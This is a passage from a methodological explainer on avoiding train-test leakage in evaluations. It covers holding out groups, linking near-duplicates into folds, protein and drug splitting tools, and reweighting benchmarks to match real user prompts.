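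The company can get the right figure by drawing 200 tickets at random from those that arrived after the model's release. The expected score is 50%, with a margin of about 7 points if the tickets are independent. The company should keep tickets that resemble public code, because such tickets will also come up in use. The estimate holds only while the mix of tickets stays the same, and the mix may change once employees learn which tickets the model handles well.

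## Holding out groups and filtering by distance in text data

A company that tests on a random sample of its own support tickets doesn't need a special split. Without such a sample, a developer can use blocks and buffers, but an outsider can only choose and weight the test items.

### What to hold out together

In text, a block can be everything from one template, author, code repository, dataset or topic. A useful rule is to hold out the smallest unit that will be new to the model in the intended use. For example, the developer of a coding assistant should hold out whole repositories if the assistant will work on unfamiliar projects, but single files are enough if it will only work on further files from the training repositories.

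| Block | What a new case would be | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A new problem in a familiar style | Other templates from the same generator |
| Author | A text by someone new | Stock problems that many people write |
| Code repository | A new project | Code copied between projects |
| Dataset | A new source of cases | Items that several datasets share |
| Topic | A new subject | Methods common to many subjects |

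*Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) gives an example of a splitting unit that is too small. The data combine 149,195 original posts with about 113,000 altered copies, which add examples to the rarer categories. A random split treats every record as a separate unit, so a post can be in the test set while its copies are in the training set. A search for shared word sequences finds only the copies that stay close to the original wording. The researchers therefore split the original posts first and kept a copy only if its parent was in the training set, which meant discarding about 30% of the copies. They had to infer the parents by comparing vocabulary, so they may have misplaced some heavily reworded copies.

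For MuSR, a mystery and all its duplicates are still too small a group to hold out, because training on some of the generator's mysteries also raised scores on the others.

Holding out too large a unit tests a different task. If a developer removes all geometry from training, a geometry test measures whether the model can work out the subject from scratch, which few users need. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test had a milder version of this problem when it held out Mosscap, the main source of password-extraction attempts. But a smaller unit would have leaked, because the Mosscap group in that test included a second dataset, Gandalf, with the same system prompts.

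Held-out groups can also be groups of users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, grouped WildChat users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. They finetuned one model on prompts from one group and a second model on prompts from another, then tested both on new prompts from the second group. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the second model's answers in 88% of comparisons on average. This figure measures how often the first model's answers were judged worse, not how much worse they were. Part of the second model's advantage may come from near-duplicates, because it was trained on prompts from the same users who wrote the test prompts, and people often send variations of the same request.

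### Linking near-duplicates

Sometimes the data have no labels for the groups that matter. Criminals build many phishing websites from the same kit, for instance, but *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of such sites, notes that the kit is usually unknown. A developer can then build groups from the similarities between items:

1. Shortlist similar pairs, have a judge decide which are near-duplicates, and link those.
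2. Start from any item and collect everything linked to it, then everything linked to those items, until nothing new turns up. The result is a connected set. Repeat this for the remaining items.
3. Put each connected set into a single fold.
4. When a fold serves as the test set, drop any training text from outside the folds, such as a web page, that is linked to an item in it.

Suppose a developer has six programming exercises, and the judge links two exercises if solving one largely solves the other.

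| Exercise | Linked to |
|---|---|
| A. Check whether two lists share an element | B, C |
| B. Return the elements that two lists share | A, C |
| C. Return the shared elements in sorted order | A, B, D |
| D. Sort a list | C |
| E. Find the volume of a sphere from its radius | F |
| F. Find the volume of a sphere from its diameter | E |

The connected sets are {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}. When the first set is the test fold, the model trains only on E and F. If a web page contains a function for the volume of a sphere, the developer drops that page when testing on E and F.

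A and D are in the same set only because C involves both finding shared elements and sorting. So a model tested on A cannot be trained on D, although D would not help it on A. A buffer around A alone would remove B and C but keep D, E and F. This would waste less data, but the developer would have to train a separate model for every test item.

False links can merge most items into one group. If a judge compares each of 1,000 unrelated items with 40 others chosen at random and wrongly links 5% of the pairs, each item has two false links on average. If the errors are independent, these links connect about 80% of the items into a single group. The 5% rate is close to the highest error rate of the first judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used. A second, stricter judge is therefore more important for grouping items than for a simple contamination search.

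*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of discarded computer hardware, avoids long chains by building groups around centres. An ungrouped image becomes a centre, and every other ungrouped image whose 64-bit fingerprint differs from its own by at most 6 bits joins its group. The share of test images with a group mate in training was 75% under a random split and zero under the group split, but that count excludes similar images in different groups. Among the six exercises, a group centred on A would include B and C and leave D on its own. C and D are linked but could then land in different folds, so the developer would also have to drop C from training whenever D is in the test set.

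Researchers have used versions of this procedure on text. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) clusters the sentences from a typing experiment by vocabulary, using a similarity threshold of 0.5, and assigns whole clusters to training, validation or test data. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) combines a group block with a buffer. It removes training patents that belong to the same family as a validation or test patent, then filters out near-duplicates across the split using a much higher similarity threshold of 0.95. That threshold catches little beyond near-copies, so the procedure relies mainly on the family labels to remove related patents.

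A developer can also remove the overlapping test item rather than the training item. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained from scratch on Polish texts from before 1918. After removing duplicates from the corpus, the researchers held out 2,944 documents at random. For 51 of these, at least 90% of the five-word sequences still occurred in the training data, mostly because two libraries had scanned the same book or one newspaper issue had two catalogue numbers. The researchers moved every document with at least 50% overlap back into training, 180 in total. They repeated the measurement until no such document remained, because each returned document could overlap with others still held out.

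Removing test items keeps all the training data, but the remaining test items are unusual. That suits a researcher who wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar text. The score would be too low for a library whose readers mostly ask about widely reprinted books.

Training a large language model from scratch once per fold is far too expensive. A developer can instead train it once, leaving out all text within a buffer around the benchmark questions, but this also removes useful material. For example, a model trained without any duplicates of MBPP exercises would be worse at programming than the one the developer wants to release, so its score would apply to unfamiliar tasks and not to the product's everyday use. Finetuning and training small classifiers are cheap enough to repeat for each fold and for several buffer widths.

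### How biologists split proteins and drugs

Biologists have automated much of this work because proteins with a common ancestor resemble each other. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, present a program that accepts any measure of similarity, so a developer could also use it for text. It looks for the split with the lowest leakage:

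L = (total similarity of pairs in different folds) / (total similarity of all pairs).

Finding the best split is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient exact method for large datasets. DataSAIL therefore groups the data into a small number of clusters, often 50, and then uses an optimization program to assign whole clusters to folds. The user sets the fold sizes and can require each fold to have the same mix of categories.

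A random split into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data has an L of about 0.34 for any large dataset, because 34% of all pairs are in different folds (1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34). *Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026) compares DataSAIL with the splits that came with several datasets. DataSAIL lowered L from 0.33 to 0.22 on Tox21, a set of toxicity measurements, and from 0.068 to 0.025 on PLINDER, a collection of proteins with bound molecules, although PLINDER's original split was designed to reduce leakage. On PINDER, a collection of protein pairs, the original split was better, with an L of 0.007 compared with 0.014 for DataSAIL.

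Even when the total is low, some test items may be close to the training data, because one exact copy hardly changes a sum over millions of pairs. *Refnd* (2026) instead measures how similar each test peptide (a short protein) is to its nearest neighbour in training. Splitting by clusters left many test peptides above the chosen limit of 50% similarity, probably because members of different clusters can still be close, like exercises C and D. A method based on a graph of similar peptides left only a few above the limit.

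The choice of unit can matter more than the choice of program. In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026) used DataSAIL to test models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. Their dataset has 12,010 proteins but only 1,354 small molecules, so many molecules occur with several proteins. The table shows the results for one model, ProSmith, which they retrained for every split.

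| Unit held out | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | 0.957 |
| Clusters of similar proteins | 0.889 |
| Single molecules | 0.792 |
| Clusters of similar molecules | 0.555 |
| Clusters of both | 0.530 |

The score of 0.889 is a reasonable estimate for a laboratory that tests new enzymes on familiar molecules, but the model is barely better than chance on unfamiliar ones. ProSmith's AUC was 0.954 on the original split, which had filtered out similar proteins but not similar molecules.

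Coding tasks also have two sides, such as the repository and the type of bug. A split by repository leaves the same types of bug in training and test data, much as a split by protein leaves the same molecules in both. Holding out both sides at once also leaves less data. DataSAIL, for example, has to discard every pair whose protein and molecule are in different folds.

In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) removed training examples that were too similar to those in an existing benchmark. Models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein learn from PDBbind, a database of proteins with bound molecules, and researchers usually test them on a benchmark called CASF. Graber and colleagues removed a training example if its protein, its molecule and the molecule's position all resembled those of a test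 example and the two binding strengths differed by less than a factor of ten. They also removed examples with nearly the same molecule as a test example and a similar binding strength.

Before filtering, 49% of the test examples had a near-duplicate in the training data. The filter removed only 4% of the training data, and a second step removed another 7.8% to reduce repetition within the training set, producing a dataset called CleanSplit. Retraining Pafnucy, an established model, on CleanSplit raised its typical error from 1.05 to 1.48 on a logarithmic scale, or from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30 in binding strength. A simple program that averaged the binding strengths of the five most similar training examples had an error of 1.52 on the original data, so much of Pafnucy's earlier advantage over this program had come from near-duplicates.

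The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the rise, because the second step removed more data than the first and still improved the test scores of the researchers' own model, GEMS. But the filter may make models look slightly worse than they are, because it removes close neighbours whose binding strength would help the model and keeps those whose binding strength would mislead it. A filter for text should remove close neighbours even when their answers differ, because a model that has learned to solve one version of the remora problem can solve another version with a different answer.

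### Plotting the score against distance

An outsider who can search the training data but cannot retrain the model can instead find the nearest training text for each test question, group the questions by their distance from it, and plot each group's average score. The plot resembles the curve of R² against buffer radius for the African forests, but Ploton and colleagues tested the same pixels at every radius, whereas each group here contains different questions. If the distant questions are harder, the score will fall with distance even if the model gained nothing from nearby training data.

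Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and duplicates do not help the model at all.

| Problems | With a duplicate | Without a duplicate | Model's score on either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 80% |
| Hard | 40 | 60 | 20% |

The model solves 80 of the 130 problems with duplicates, or 62%, and 20 of the 70 without, or 29%. The entire 33-point gap comes from difficulty and disappears if the evaluator compares only problems of the same difficulty. CodeForces publishes the difficulty ratings needed for this, but many benchmarks do not.

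A related control benchmark can also reveal the problem. Suppose an evaluator has other programming problems with the same mix of difficulty but no duplicates in the training data. If the model again solves 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, difficulty explains the gap. If it solves only 65% of the easy ones, the 15-point drop is a rough estimate of how much the duplicates raised the original score on easy problems. The control must be free of duplicates, and HumanEval may not be, since its short Python functions are about as ordinary as MBPP's exercises.

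Researchers who can retrain the model can separate difficulty from distance more directly. Graber and colleagues trained GEMS separately on the full database and on CleanSplit, and reported its error for the whole benchmark and for the 144 test examples that never had a near-duplicate in training. The error for the other 141 can be estimated from these figures.

| Training data | Error, near-duplicate in the full database | Error, no near-duplicate | Error, whole benchmark |
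|---|---|---|---|
| Full database | 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| CleanSplit | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.31 |

The two groups differ by 0.60 with the full database but by only about 0.12 with the near-duplicates removed, so difficulty accounts for at most a small part of the original gap.

For text, an evaluator should group questions by whether a judge finds a duplicate as well as by cosine similarity. Grouping by similarity alone mixes real duplicates with merely similar texts. Similar texts that weren't duplicates gave Olmo 3 little or no gain, so including them would hide part of the duplicates' effect.

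### Matching a benchmark to real prompts

Distance matching and target weighting start from the cases a model will face. For a chatbot, these are its users' prompts. Suppose an evaluator has a sample of real prompts and a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and can find the nearest training text for each prompt and question.

| Nearest training text | Share of benchmark | Share of user prompts | Model's score |
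|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Related text | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Nothing close | 5% | 20% | 30% |

The ordinary benchmark score is 82.5%. Weighted by the users' proportions, the score is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 69%.

To match distances, the evaluator can select benchmark questions in the same proportions as the prompts. Only 50 questions have nothing close in training, and they must make up 20% of the selection, so the selection can have at most 250 questions. Weighting keeps all 1,000 questions but gives each of the 50 distant ones four times the weight it would have in a plain average. Its effective sample size is about 584, so it is more precise than the selection of 250. A developer could also use the whole benchmark and create the right distances by removing training data, as ecologists do.

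Both calculations assume that benchmark questions are as hard as user prompts at the same distance. To relax this assumption, the evaluator can also match other properties, such as language, length and type of task. Brenning and Suesse do this for maps with a method called raking. For prompts, raking adjusts the weights until the distances have the right proportions, then does the same for type of task, and repeats both steps until both sets of proportions are right. The evaluator needs to know only the overall share of each property, not of every combination.

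Weighting fails if some kinds of prompt have no counterpart in the benchmark, and safety tests may have large gaps like this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The average similarity was about 0.19 within the benchmarks and 0.06 between the benchmarks and the queries. The 0.06 figure may partly reflect how varied ordinary queries are, and attackers' prompts may be much closer to the benchmarks. But reweighting a set of harmful requests cannot make it representative of everyday use.

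An evaluator who lacks suitable questions for some prompts can exclude those prompts from the claim, which limits it to an area of applicability. If the benchmark in the example had no questions far from the training data, its score would apply to only 80% of the prompts.

Nobody seems to have published a distance-matched or target-weighted score of a language model for real user prompts. The closest work is by Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, who predicted how models would score on one set of programming problems from their results on others. They fitted one probability model to the prompts of the old benchmarks and another to the new prompts. Each old problem then received the weight

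w = (probability among the new prompts) / (probability among the old prompts).

Across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, the predicted share of problems solved on the first attempt was off by 2.15% on average. The prediction did not require solutions or tests for the new problems, which is useful because user prompts rarely come with reference answers.

The method requires every kind of new prompt to occur among the old ones. Shi and colleagues cap extreme weights to keep a few problems from dominating the result, which can bias the prediction. The weights depend only on the prompts, not on the training data, so if the old problems have near-duplicates in training and the new ones do not, the prediction will be too high. Shi and colleagues suggest using such discrepancies as a sign of contamination.

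User prompts also change, so an evaluator would have to update the weights. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of WildChat prompts using MAUVE, a measure that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between training prompts and those from later months, and 0.05 between prompts from different places. Weights based on users in California could be quite wrong for users in Tokyo.

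### Which methods carry over

The methods differ most in whether the evaluator needs access to the training data.

| Method | What it needs | Who can apply it | How well it transfers to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Control of training and a reliable judge of near-duplicates | Developers, and outsiders who train their own classifiers | Well for finetuning and classifiers; for pretraining, usually one buffer width at most |
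| Group block | Control of training and labels for the right unit | The same people | Well if the unit will be new in the intended use |
| Time block | Dated questions and a known training cutoff | Anyone | Well against copied questions, poorly against recurring types of problem |
| Distance matching | Searchable training data and a sample of the intended use | Developers, and outsiders for models with open data | Plausible but apparently untested on user prompts |
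| Target weighting | A sample of the intended use and scored test items of every kind in it | Anyone with such a sample, though weighting by distance also needs the training data | Promising for code benchmarks, apparently untested on user prompts |
| Area of applicability | Searchable training data and a distance that predicts errors | Developers, and outsiders for models with open data | Partly, because similarity between texts is an uncertain guide to errors |
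| Probability sample | A list of real cases and a way to score the answers | Developers and customers with records of use | Fully, because it needs no measure of distance |
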